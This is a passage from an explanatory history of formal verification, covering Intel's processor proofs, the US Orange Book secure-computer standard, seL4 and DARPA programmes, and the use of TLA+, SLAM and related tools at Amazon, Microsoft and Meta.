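Mistakes also become expensive once a chip is manufactured. The Pentium's microcode, the built-in instructions that control the processor, could not be changed, so Intel could not send customers a correction. The Pentium Pro, released in 1995, could load a patch of up to 60 microinstructions when the computer started. Intel had intended this feature for its own testing, but saw its value for repairs after the division bug. Patches allow some mistakes to be corrected after a chip is sold, as with software, but they cannot fix every circuit.

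Firms that sell design software, such as Cadence and Siemens, could spread the cost of developing formal tools across many customers. Chip companies already had specialist verification engineers who could use these tools. Verification takes about half of project time, according to Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), so a tool that replaces even some of the tests can save a lot of money.

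No regulator required Intel or AMD to prove their arithmetic correct. Some chips, especially those for cars, must meet safety standards, and Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule* (2025) cites a survey in which 44% of chip projects in 2024 followed at least one. But these standards cannot explain proofs about processors for ordinary desktop computers. *Chips with Confidence* reports that IBM, AMD and Centaur, a smaller processor designer, used similar methods for arithmetic. The practice therefore extended across much of the processor industry, and the industry's shared costs and tools are enough to explain it.

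### How many projects use formal tools

Siemens and the Wilson Research Group regularly survey chip projects. According to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, 35% of designs in the 2022 survey used property checking, in which engineers write properties for a tool to prove. The survey also found that 32% used automatic formal checks, in which the tool itself generates the properties, such as that a circuit can never become permanently stuck.

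Most of the recent growth came from the automatic checks. SemiWiki reported that in 2016 nearly 35% of projects already used property checking but only about 20% used automatic checks. Siemens' *Part 9* (2022) found significantly higher use of property checking on designs with more than 10 million gates. The figures leave out most of the industry's routine proof work, because the survey tries to exclude equivalence checking.

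The survey also covers first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough to go into production. Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* reports a rate of 30% to 33% from 2010 to 2020, apart from 26% in 2018. The rate then fell to 24% in 2022 and 14.4% in 2024. Harry Foster, Siemens' chief verification scientist, announced in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that it was down to 5%.

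Part of the fall may come from a change in who answered the survey. Until 2022, Siemens recruited people from industry lists, including members of its own training site. In 2024 it began using a company that supplies survey participants, and *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against treating the two periods as exactly comparable. This change does not affect the fall from 14.4% to 5%, but the 2026 figure comes from only about 320 people on chip projects, many of them working on processors and AI accelerators, which are unusually complex.

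These figures show that proving parts of a chip correct is not enough to make the whole chip work. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points out that a product can fail when hardware, firmware and power management interact, even if every block is correct and every formal property passes. The figures do not show that formal tools are ineffective, since harder projects may use more of them and still fail more often.

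### Flaws that proof missed

Processor bugs continued after Intel adopted formal verification. In 1997 people discovered that a short sequence of instructions could freeze a Pentium until someone restarted it. In 2014 Intel faced a bug in the Haswell processors' feature for coordinating parallel programs. Both bugs were outside the arithmetic that Intel had worked hardest to prove correct.

Spectre, a security flaw made public in 2018, was a more serious problem for proof because it could occur even when the processor calculated everything correctly. To save time, modern processors predict which instructions a program will need next and run them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but may leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.

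Suppose a processor guesses wrongly which instruction to run next, and that instruction reads a secret number, 77, and uses it to fetch entry 77 of a table. The processor discards the result, but entry 77 stays in the cache. An attacker can then time a read of each entry, notice that entry 77 is the fastest, and work out the secret. Every instruction has still returned the result its specification requires. McLellan notes that the problem affected every modern processor and had gone unnoticed for 20 years.

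A proof could have ruled this out only if someone had thought to include such traces in the specification. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, later adapted Intel's existing proof tools to look for leaks in the execution cluster. Symbolic simulation suits this task because a variable that stands for secret data is easy to recognise where it shouldn't be. They found previously unknown potential leaks in a part of the processor that Intel had been formally verifying for about two decades.

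## US secure computers, a government standard without enough buyers

Intel proved its arithmetic correct although no authority required it. In computer security, the US Department of Defense did publish a standard that required proof, hoping manufacturers would build products to meet it. Only a handful tried, and their products sold badly.

### Time-sharing and trial attacks

Early computers ran one job at a time, so the military could protect its secrets by locking the machine in a vault. Time-sharing, which spread in the 1960s, let many people use one computer from separate terminals, with their programs and data side by side in its memory. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the military's concern with computer security to this change. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government communications as well as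 intercepting foreign ones, told a conference that designers had to treat every user's program as hostile. Peters expected a properly designed system to cost at most about 10% more than a minimally acceptable one.

The Air Force's Military Airlift Command flew mostly unclassified missions but occasionally had to classify one. It wanted to handle them all on the same computers, which people without security clearance would also use. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts that a government task force advised in 1970 that existing technology could not do this safely.

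Two years later, a panel led by the consultant James Anderson put the cost of this limitation to the Air Force at $100 million a year. It also reported that "tiger teams" had succeeded every time they tried to break into existing systems. Roger Schell, the Air Force major who commissioned the panel, had seen people spend millions of dollars trying to secure systems, with no real success. Even if a system survived an attack, the attackers might have missed a way in. Schell wanted a mathematical argument that would also cover attacks nobody had thought of.

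### The security kernel and the Bell–LaPadula rules

Schell proposed a security kernel, a small program that sits between the hardware and all other software and checks every request to use data. If the kernel works, mistakes in the rest of the operating system cannot give anyone unauthorised access. MITRE, a federally funded research centre, built a demonstration kernel with about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions, which seemed small enough to prove correct.

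A proof also needed a definition of security. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula supplied one at MITRE in the early 1970s. Their model gives a security level to each subject (a user or a running program) and each object (such as a file). The Department of Defense (1985) later included two rules in its standard that, leaving aside special categories of information, amount to the following:

- A subject can read an object only if the subject's level is at least as high as the object's ("no read up").
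- A subject can write to an object only if the subject's level is no higher than the object's ("no write down").

Suppose an officer with secret clearance uses a text editor that an enemy agent has tampered with. The editor runs at the officer's level, so it can read a secret war plan. Without the second rule, it could copy the plan into an unclassified file for the agent to collect. The second rule blocks the copy no matter what code the editor contains, so nobody has to inspect the editor.

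Bell and LaPadula also proved a theorem that works like an invariant in the B method. If a system starts in a secure state and every change of state obeys the rules, it stays secure. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z" that responds to any request by reducing everything to the lowest security level. Everyone can then read everything without breaking either rule. It was controversial whether this refuted the model, but anyone protecting secrets would also want a rule about who may change the levels.

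Real systems also needed exceptions. A program that manages printing has to read top-secret documents and also write less secret ones to other print queues, which the second rule forbids. Designers had to exempt such programs and then show separately that they would not mix up the documents.

Programs could also leak information without breaking the rules, through covert channels. Suppose a top-secret program and an unclassified one can both open the same unclassified file, and the system stops anyone from changing the file while someone else is reading it. The top-secret program can send a 1 by reading the file and a 0 by leaving it alone. The unclassified program tries to write to the file and notes whether the system refuses. At one binary digit a second, a 1,000-character message would take a little over two hours. Engineers could not remove every such channel from a shared computer without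 making it much slower, so they settled for limiting how fast the channels could leak information. Spectre attacks later used a similar channel inside processors.

### Who would judge the proofs

Early projects to prove systems secure went badly. SRI International, a Californian research institute, began work on its Provably Secure Operating System in 1973 and produced a 400-page specification. By 1980 the team was suggesting that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system". Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35% to 40% of an operating system kernel and never finished. Autodin II, a planned military network, fell two and a half years behind schedule after problems including a court fight over the meaning of "formal specification". The Department of Defense cancelled it in 1982.

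The department also needed someone to evaluate finished products. The NSA was the obvious choice, but its communications-security staff were used to telling suppliers exactly what to build and keeping the details secret. Computer security had developed among academics, who needed to publish, and some people in the field asked why anyone should hide a system if they could prove it secure. Stephen Walker, the defence official responsible for computer security, wanted an open process that would persuade companies to put security into their ordinary products, and he proposed basing evaluation at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. According to Walker, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, pounded his desk and threatened to go to the President to stop him.

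They compromised on a separate centre, which opened within the NSA in 1981. The two groups had different professional cultures but disagreed mainly about secrecy and control, and much less about whether proof was good evidence.

### The Orange Book and the limits of class A1

The centre published its criteria in 1983, and the Department of Defense issued them as a standard in December 1985. People called the standard the Orange Book, after the colour of its cover. The ratings in this table come from Lipner and count new versions of the same product separately.

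| Class | Main addition | Ratings, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Separation of users and their data | 1 |
| C2 | Records of what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels and the Bell–LaPadula rules | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification of the design | 4 |

A1 required the same security features as B3 but stronger evidence. Developers had to specify the design formally and show that it was consistent with a formal model of security, using verification tools the centre had approved. They also had to show that the code matched the design, but could do so informally.

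Drafts of the Orange Book included a higher class, A2, which required proof of the source code. The final version left this for the future because code proof was too slow. One of the few projects to finish had verified a network security program of just over 4,000 lines, with specialists each completing perhaps 2 to 6 lines a day. Fewer than 200 people had the necessary skills. Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) had about 20,000 lines of security-critical code, which would have taken about 15 to 45 person-years to prove at that rate.

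Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, called the government's approach a "travesty of mathematical proof". They argued that a verified design gives no reason to trust a program until someone shows that the program implements the design. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code and an unrelated team wrote the specifications.

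Peter Neumann of SRI replied that proving everything from the hardware upwards was unrealistic, because the manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead by the time anyone finished. He added that code proofs were irrelevant if the specification was wrong. He thought engineers should use proof to look for flaws, and would gain most by starting with the design.

Experience at the System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, bore out Boyer and Moore's worry about separate teams. On early projects, the programmers finished first and departed from the written design, so the mathematicians ended up deriving their formal specification from the code. The contractor did better on a later project, Blacker, where the formal team also had to check the design documents and the code.

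The best figures on costs and benefits come from LOCK, a secure computer designed to meet or exceed A1, which Honeywell and its successor, Secure Computing, developed from 1987. Smith (2001), in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, reports that the formal work took 37,581 hours and added 58% to the cost of the security-critical software. The formal work found 68% of the flaws detected in LOCK's critical security mechanisms. But when the company turned LOCK into a product that filtered military email, only 14% of all the flaws found were of a kind that formal work could detect, because most were outside the security model.

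LOCK's formal work included comparing the specification with the code, so it does not test Neumann's strategy in isolation. Boyer and Moore were right that an A1 rating established little about the running program, but if A1 had required proofs of the code in 1985, there would probably have been no A1 products.

### SCOMP, Blacker and the VAX kernel

In 1985, SCOMP became the first system to earn an A1 rating. The approved tools were slow and could not fully process a complex specification, so engineers did much of the analysis by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When it planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, and the company dropped the formal work.

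Blacker was a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network. Work began in 1984, and Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. The design proof left out the devices' encryption functions because the developers thought proving both kinds of security was beyond the state of the art.

The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) conceived a security kernel for its popular VAX computers in 1981. It had a working prototype by 1984 but did not begin full trials with customers until late 1989. The trials went well, and the developers were confident of an A1 rating. DEC cancelled the product in 1990 after Lipner, the manager responsible, decided that too few people would buy it. The product ran on ageing hardware, lacked support for Ethernet networks, and was a time-sharing system while customers were moving to individual workstations.

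### Why so few people bought them

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Years of development and evaluation made secure products expensive and out of date. Government agencies would announce strict security requirements, then waive them and buy something cheaper and newer. Low sales meant each customer had to bear more of the development cost. To recover $30 million in development and evaluation costs, for example, a vendor would have to charge 3,000 buyers $10,000 each, but 30 buyers $1 million each.

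Export controls made the market even smaller. DEC expected restrictions on B3 and A1 operating systems to interfere with sales even to close NATO allies. The government had a motive for keeping these systems from foreigners, since secure foreign computers are harder to spy on. It also restricted exports of the approved proof tools. It made their developers convert the tools to run on the NSA centre's Multics computer just as other users were moving to stand-alone machines.

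Private companies did not make up for the missing military sales. Banks worried more about someone altering their data than reading it, and they had no system of clearances and classifications for the Bell–LaPadula rules to enforce. Most were content with security functions like those in class C.

Unlike RATP, which could refuse a product that lacked proof, the NSA's centre could rate a computer but could not make the rest of the government buy it. The history of class C2 suggests that this mattered. In 1987 a government committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and vendors responded. They had completed 12 C2 evaluations by 1990 and another 20 by 1998. A similar order for A1 might not have worked as well, because C2 was much easier to achieve.

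Overall, Lipner thinks that the Orange Book made manufacturers more aware of security but diverted researchers into unproductive work, including formal models of rules that few customers wanted. He had helped to review the Orange Book and had cancelled DEC's kernel, so he is partly judging his own work.

### The European approach and the Common Criteria

America's allies wrote their own criteria. Many Europeans, especially in Britain, thought the Orange Book was seriously flawed because each higher class required both stronger evidence and, up to B3, more security functions. The VAX kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, and overseas observers thought such complexity partly explained why even design proofs were so difficult.

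A device that only passes data from an unclassified network to a secret one, and never sends anything back, is a good candidate for proof because it does one simple thing. But to earn an Orange Book rating of A1, it would also have to include functions such as user identification, access lists and labelled printouts, most of which it does not need.

The Europeans therefore separated the two scales. A developer could choose a short list of security functions and then show with high assurance that the product performed them. The Common Criteria, an international standard that replaced both the Orange Book and the European criteria in the late 1990s, largely adopted this approach. It has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. One of the people behind the Orange Book complained that customers would now pick whatever they wanted and "get hurt real bad".

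The new standard did not settle the argument over code proof. EAL7 requires a formal security model, a formal high-level design and a proof that the two correspond. But it accepts a semi-formal description of the more detailed design, and a demonstration rather than a formal proof that the code matches that design.

Evaluations under the Common Criteria at first required as much paperwork as those under the Orange Book, and evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. In 2014 the officials running the American scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost and replaced them with narrowly specified tests of particular features.

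### Tokeneer, admired but not followed up

The NSA had meanwhile gone to Britain to find out whether formal methods could be affordable. It asked Praxis, the firm that built SHOLIS, to redevelop part of Tokeneer, an experimental system that controls access to a secure enclave. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006), which had two NSA co-authors, concluded that developers could produce low-defect software that met EAL5 requirements.

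According to AdaCore, a software tools company, Praxis wrote 9,939 lines in 260 working days, or 38 lines a day. Those days included specification, design and testing, while the earlier estimate of 2 to 6 lines a day covered only verification. The two projects proved different things, so the figures do not measure progress in proof alone. But they show that a project using formal methods no longer had to be extremely slow.

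Jones and Thomas report that the NSA could not find any faults in the software, that Praxis trained two NSA interns to extend it, and that the agency called the team's productivity the highest it had ever seen. Yet the NSA ordered no further projects, and the work did not lead to sales of Praxis's SPARK tools. Jones and Thomas do not explain why, but the people at the NSA who sponsored research may have had little influence over those who bought systems.

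In 2008 the NSA released the whole project so that others could study it. Route Fifty's *NSA posts secrets to writing secure code* (2008) reported that a survey of the finished code had found no defects. AdaCore later counted four defects since delivery, or about 0.4 per thousand lines, which is still very low.

### seL4 and the DARPA programmes

In 2009 a research team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, behaves as its specification says. The Orange Book had postponed this kind of proof. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 20 person-years, including roughly nine spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Over the other 11, the team verified between three and four lines per person per day, within the range estimated in the 1980s.

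The proof worked partly because the kernel was small and the team designed it to be verified. Later proofs covered the compiled code and the flow of information between programs, though not leaks through timing. The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Contractors rebuilt the software for a small drone and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Hired attackers had taken over the original drone fairly easily. On the rebuilt helicopter, DARPA gave them control of the part of the computer that ran the camera, and they could not reach the flight controls from there. Schell's objection to trial attacks still applies, but in this case a proof about the kernel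 supported the result.

HACMS relied on specialists, but a later DARPA programme, PROVERS, aims to make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes how difficult this was at BAE Systems, a defence company. The engineers did not want to learn new specification languages. One tool required seven lines of annotation to verify a five-line loop. The code also had no documented requirements for individual functions, so nobody had written down what a proof should show.

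Automatic tools needed less effort but produced more than 160,000 warnings, about 40,000 of which concerned library code that the project used. Their results also differed. On a short test file with several known bugs, one tool gave 17 warnings, two others gave three and one, and two gave none. Unlike Astrée at Airbus, these were general tools that nobody had specialised for the code.

Another PROVERS team, led by Collins Aerospace, is using AI to write the specifications. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on requirements for an infant incubator's temperature control and alarms. An AI coding system working alone completed no formal contracts in 33 minutes. When the team gave it reusable rules for translating English requirements and fed the verification tools'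 error messages back to it, it produced more than 40 contracts and application code that passed the formal checks. People still have to check whether the contracts capture what the English requirements meant.

Some of the older work did reach users. By 2001 military and government sites were using the mail filter based on LOCK, and LOCK's security architecture was the basis of Sidewinder, a commercial firewall. In 2014 BAE Systems was still selling an updated version of SCOMP, the only one of the Orange Book's high-security systems to survive. PROVERS was at an earlier stage in May 2026. The Collins team had a proof of concept for the incubator and was still planning to support seL4 applications written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.

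## Amazon and Microsoft, where proof was a commercial choice

Most American commercial software is not certified by any authority, and few of its customers ask for proofs as RATP did. Software companies decide for themselves how much checking to pay for, and most have paid for tests and reviews. Amazon and Microsoft also used formal methods in a few places, mainly where a fault would be expensive to repair after release.

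### The economics of patching

Intel could not fix Pentium chips it had already sold, but a company that runs software on its own servers can often fix a bug within hours. If a bug in an online shop shows customers the wrong delivery date for an afternoon, the loss may be too small to justify a proof.

Frequent updates also make proofs go out of date. If a company changes a program every day, a proof that took a specialist a month may no longer apply the next day unless tools can redo it automatically. Software licences commonly exclude most liability, so the seller may bear little of the harm a bug does to its customers.

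Patching cannot undo every kind of damage. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other companies, explain that their systems could already recover from many bugs, but no recovery mechanism could restore customer data that a bug had permanently destroyed (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015). The size of AWS also made rare bugs more pressing. Its storage service, S3, was handling 1.1 million requests a second by 2013, so something that goes wrong once in a billion requests would happen about every 15 minutes.

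### How Amazon came to TLA+

Chris Newcombe was dissatisfied with the bugs that remained in systems he had designed and reviewed at Amazon. He did not at first consider formal methods, because of the common view that they worked only on tiny problems and brought little benefit for the effort. He changed his mind when the researcher Pamela Zave used a modelling language called Alloy to find serious bugs in Chord, a respected design from MIT for networks of cooperating computers.

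Newcombe found Alloy too limited for Amazon's data structures. He then came across TLA+, a specification language created by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in the appendix to a paper on an algorithm that Amazon's engineers knew well. He also had confidence in TLA+ because engineers at DEC and Compaq had used it to check how their Alpha processors shared data.

Amazon's engineers started using TLA+ in 2011, but Newcombe struggled to interest colleagues who had almost no spare time. His opportunity came with DynamoDB, a database that Amazon launched in January 2012 and that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Tim Rath, who designed the copying and recovery mechanisms, had tested them heavily and written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs. He wanted more confidence, so he learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks.

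### Two clients and one record

A TLA+ model describes the states a system can be in, the steps it may take and the properties it must have. Suppose two clients, A and B, each want to add 1 to a number, x, in a shared record. The number starts at 0. A state consists of x, each client's private copy of it, and whether each client is waiting, has read the record or has finished. Each client can take two steps:

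- **Read:** if the client is waiting, it copies x.
- **Write:** if the client has read the record, it sets x to its copy plus 1 and finishes.

The invariant is that x equals the number of clients that have finished.

A model checker called TLC checks the invariant in every state that these steps can reach. The four steps can happen in six orders. In two of them, one client finishes before the other begins, and x correctly ends at 2. The other four break the invariant, as in this sequence:

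| Step | A's copy | B's copy | x | Clients finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| A reads | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| B reads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A writes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B writes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

B has overwritten A's update. One remedy is to let a client write only if x still equals its copy, and otherwise have it go back to waiting and read again. Then x rises by 1 exactly when a client finishes, and the invariant always holds.

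This model treats the comparison and the write as a single step. If a programmer implements them as two steps, the other client can act between them and the bug returns, even though the model is correct.

Real designs have far more states than this, so Amazon's engineers checked limited instances that they judged large enough to reveal any mistake.

### The 35-step bug

Rath ran TLC on a cluster of ten machines and found that DynamoDB could lose data if failures and recoveries happened in a particular order while other work was going on. The shortest sequence that exposed the bug had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed it. Newcombe and colleagues report that AWS had seen many combinations of events at least as complicated, so even a sequence this long could matter.

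They list results for six components. The line counts are for the models, without comments.

| Component | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3, network algorithm | 804 | Two bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3, redistribution of data | 645 | One bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB, replication | 939 | Three bugs, with sequences of up to 35 steps |
| EBS (disk storage), volume management | 102 | Three bugs |
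| Lock manager, data structure | 223 | More confidence, but one bug missed |
| Lock manager, replication | 318 | One bug, and an optimisation verified |

The engineers missed the bug in the lock manager because they had checked only that nothing bad could happen, not that every request would eventually succeed.

The models also helped Amazon make its systems faster. Engineers could try removing a lock or relaxing the order of messages, and TLC would quickly show whether the change was safe. Newcombe and colleagues write that they would not have dared to make some of these changes without this check. A company can therefore benefit from a model even when the original design has no bugs.

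Colleagues usually asked the engineers how they knew that the code matched the verified design. Newcombe et al. answer that the engineers did not know. TLA+ also could not help them predict some kinds of overload. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 900. If it pauses briefly, clients give up waiting and resend their requests, so the server now faces 1,800. It falls further behind, which causes clients to resend even more. Customers cannot use the service, even though every component is following its design.

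### "Exhaustively testable pseudo-code"

Newcombe called his presentation to Amazon's engineers "Debugging Designs". He and his colleagues described TLA+ as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" (pseudo-code is an informal, program-like sketch of an algorithm). At first they avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof", and did not mention that TLA stands for "temporal logic of actions". Cliff Jones's publisher had also worried about the word "formal", and Collins Aerospace kept its own list of code words.

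The programmers seem to have objected mainly to the reputation of formal methods. Immediately after the presentation, an S3 team asked for help with a new algorithm. The team had already considered writing a Java program to try every possible execution, which is what a model checker does. Engineers from beginners to senior staff could get useful results from TLA+ after two or three weeks. By 2015, seven teams had used it on ten large systems, and managers were setting aside time for it.

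Describing TLA+ in friendlier terms did not make its mathematics easier for everyone. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025), Brooker and Desai report that many engineers struggled with TLA+ when its use spread beyond the first teams. They also complain that universities rarely teach even basic formal reasoning. The early volunteers were probably keener than most, so their quick success is weak evidence of how the average programmer would have fared.

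### Amazon's wider set of methods

Amazon turned to P, a language in which engineers describe a system as state machines that send one another messages, which is closer to how they already think about their services. AWS has developed P since 2019 and used it when it changed S3 so that reading an object after an update would always return the new version. In 2023 it added PObserve, which compares logs from running systems with the P specification. This can reveal where code departs from the design, but only in executions that happen.

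Brooker and Desai also include several kinds of testing. In property-based testing, a tool generates random inputs and checks that a stated property holds for each. In deterministic simulation, engineers run a distributed system on a simulator that controls timing, failures and the order of messages, so they can replay a rare failure exactly. These methods can miss bugs, and Brooker and Desai call them "semi-formal".

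AWS reserves full proofs for small pieces of code where the benefits are large:

- Cedar is a language for rules about who may do what. Its developers proved security properties of a version written in Dafny, a language designed for verification. Customers use a faster version written in Rust, which the team tests against the proved one.
- Firecracker runs customers' virtual machines. Its developers proved key properties of the code through which an untrusted customer's machine communicates with the computer it runs on.
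- AWS engineers found ways to speed up RSA encryption by as much as 94% on one of the company's processors. They proved the changes correct with a theorem prover called HOL Light.

The encryption proof shows why a cloud company might pay for proof without outside pressure. Encryption takes up a large share of the processor time in AWS's data centres, so the company can recover the cost of one proof across many machines.

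### Checking the S3 storage node

S3's newer storage software, ShardStore, was harder to prove correct because it had more than 40,000 lines of Rust and changed constantly. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) compares it with a verified storage system that needed seven lines of proof for every line of code. At that rate, ShardStore would have needed about 300,000 lines of proof. The team chose "lightweight formal methods", accepting weaker guarantees in return for automated checks that ordinary engineers could maintain.

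For each main component, the team wrote a reference model, a much simpler program that should give the same answers. For example, ShardStore finds data through an elaborate index on disk, while the reference model uses a plain look-up table. A tool generates a random series of operations, such as storing 7 under key 3, restarting and reading key 3. It runs the series on both programs and compares the results. If they differ, the tool tries to shorten the series so that engineers have a simpler problem to study. It cut one failing series from 61 operations to six.

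The team added crashes and disk errors to these tests, and used other tools to vary the order in which simultaneous tasks ran. It routinely ran tens of millions of random series before releasing a new version.

The checks stopped 16 problems from reaching customers. One could make ShardStore lose other data that it had safely stored. This required a piece of data just long enough to spill onto a second disk page, a crash that lost only that page, and a random identifier whose last bytes matched the marker at the start of every piece of data. Judging by their descriptions, two of the 16 were mistakes in the reference models, so about 14 were in ShardStore itself.

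Two specialists worked on the models and checks for nine months and a third for three, or 21 person-months in all. Engineers with no background in formal methods then took over most of the work. S3 keeps copies of data on several machines, so a crash on one would not lose customers' data. Amazon checked crashes so carefully partly to avoid having to rebuild a failed machine's contents from the other copies.

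Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* credits the approach with "nearly all of the benefits" of traditional proofs. Bornholt and colleagues are more careful, and describe a bug that the checks missed because every test used a very large cache, so the code for fetching uncached data rarely ran. A proof of the same property would have had to cover that code. The bug was instead found by a person reviewing the code.

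### Microsoft's driver verifier

Microsoft could patch Windows, but many of the crashes its customers complained about came from other companies' code. A device driver is a program that connects the operating system to a piece of equipment, such as a printer. Most Windows drivers ran inside the kernel, the core of the system, where one mistake could crash the whole computer, and users then blamed Windows. According to figures cited in *Improving the Reliability of Commodity Operating Systems*, by Swift, Bershad and Levy, drivers caused 85% of recently reported Windows XP failures, and there were more than 35,000 different drivers.

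*SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004) describes how Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft Research began building a checker called SLAM in 2000. Ball knew program analysis, and Rajamani had worked on hardware verification. SLAM checked only that a driver followed Windows' rules, such as acquiring and releasing a lock alternately, and they did not try to prove that the driver did its job. The same rules applied to thousands of drivers, so Microsoft could spread the cost of writing the rules.

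Consider a driver that contains these lines, and suppose that x does not change between them:

if x > 0 then acquire the lock
copy the data
if x > 0 then release the lock

SLAM first makes a simplified version of the program that keeps the order of the instructions but replaces the data with a few true-or-false facts. At the start, the only fact is whether the driver holds the lock. Since the simplified program does not track x, either test can come out true or false, and SLAM finds a path that releases the lock without acquiring it.

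SLAM then checks whether the original program could follow that path. It could not, because x would have to be above 0 at the second test but not at the first. SLAM adds "x > 0" to its list of facts and tries again. The two tests now always give the same result, so no path breaks the rule. The simplified program can do everything the original can, so the result also holds for the original.

In March 2001 SLAM found its first real bug, in a floppy disk driver that a Windows manager had supplied as a challenge. Turning SLAM into a product, Static Driver Verifier, took much longer. Ball and colleagues recall that in spring 2003 most people in the Windows division were unsure whether the project had succeeded. That November, Microsoft let outside developers try the tool on their own drivers at a conference, and almost every developer found at least one bug.

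*A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* reports that during the development of Windows 7 the tool found 270 real bugs in 140 Microsoft drivers, after all the other tools had run. Depending on the type of driver, 90% or 98% of the defects it reported were genuine. But Microsoft had no reliable figures for other companies' drivers, so these results don't show how much the tool reduced the crashes that had prompted its development.

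Microsoft later replaced SLAM inside Static Driver Verifier with a newer engine, Corral, according to *Powering the Static Driver Verifier using Corral* (2014). Corral explores a program only up to a chosen limit, so a clean result no longer covered every possible run. For a time, Microsoft required results from Static Driver Verifier, from a simpler analyser, or from both before it would certify drivers for Windows servers. This requirement gave Microsoft some of the power that RATP had over its suppliers.

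Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement* withdrew the tool from the driver kit for Windows 24H2 and made CodeQL the company's main analyser for drivers. CodeQL lets engineers search code as if it were a database. It works on more kinds of driver than SDV did, and a separate team at GitHub maintains its engine. But a search that finds no known pattern of error does not prove that a driver obeys a rule. Few of the developers who replied to the announcement regretted SDV's removal, and one wrote that Microsoft had let it decay until it was barely usable.

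### Infer and daily releases

Meta's Infer grew out of research in London on separation logic, a way of reasoning about one part of a program's memory without considering the rest. Some of the researchers founded Monoidics, which Facebook (now Meta) bought in 2013. Their method suited Facebook, which changed its software every day, because Infer could analyse a change without reanalysing the whole program.

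Infer's developers had to adapt to Meta's habits as well. Programmers fixed almost none of the possible bugs when Infer listed them after an overnight run, but about 70% when it commented on each change during code review. The research behind Infer had been about proof, but its developers gave up trying to prove that programs had no memory errors and concentrated on reporting bugs that programmers would act on.

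### Selected services at very large firms

These cases cover a small part of commercial software. *TLA+ at AWS*, from the TLA+ Conference, reports more than 100 TLA+ models created inside Amazon, but S3 alone consists of hundreds of services. The size of these firms also matters. If a specialist cost $200,000 a year, the initial work on ShardStore would have cost about $350,000. That is very little for a company storing trillions of objects, but a small software firm might have to give up hiring an engineer or two to pay for it.

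Most of the evidence also comes from the companies' own staff, who had reason to report successes. They counted the bugs they found but did not compare failure rates between similar teams that did and did not use formal methods. Newcombe and colleagues are sure they would not have found some of the bugs any other way. This is believable for the 35-step bug, which had survived extensive testing, but harder to judge for the others.

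DynamoDB, Amazon's first success with TLA+, was at the centre of a large AWS outage in October 2025. Amazon, quoted in InfoQ (2025), blamed a hidden race condition in the automated system that manages DynamoDB's entries in the internet's address directory. A race condition is an error that depends on the order in which processes act. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that the entry for one region came back empty, so other services could not find the database. Rath's model had covered a different system, which copies data between DynamoDB's own machines.

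## Universities and research funding in Europe and the United States

Amazon's engineers complained that universities rarely teach even basic formal reasoning, yet many of the tools in the earlier cases began in universities or public laboratories. Researchers advance mainly by publishing, so they may gain little from the years of maintenance that make a tool fit for industry. If some countries or disciplines rewarded this maintenance better than others, that could partly explain why formal methods spread unevenly.

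### The 1979 argument against program proofs

The best-known academic attack on program proofs also concerned what researchers have reason to spend their time on. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians have examined and used it, and rarely because someone has derived it from axioms. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. If the theorem is interesting, other people restate it, generalise it and apply it elsewhere, and any of these steps may expose a mistake.

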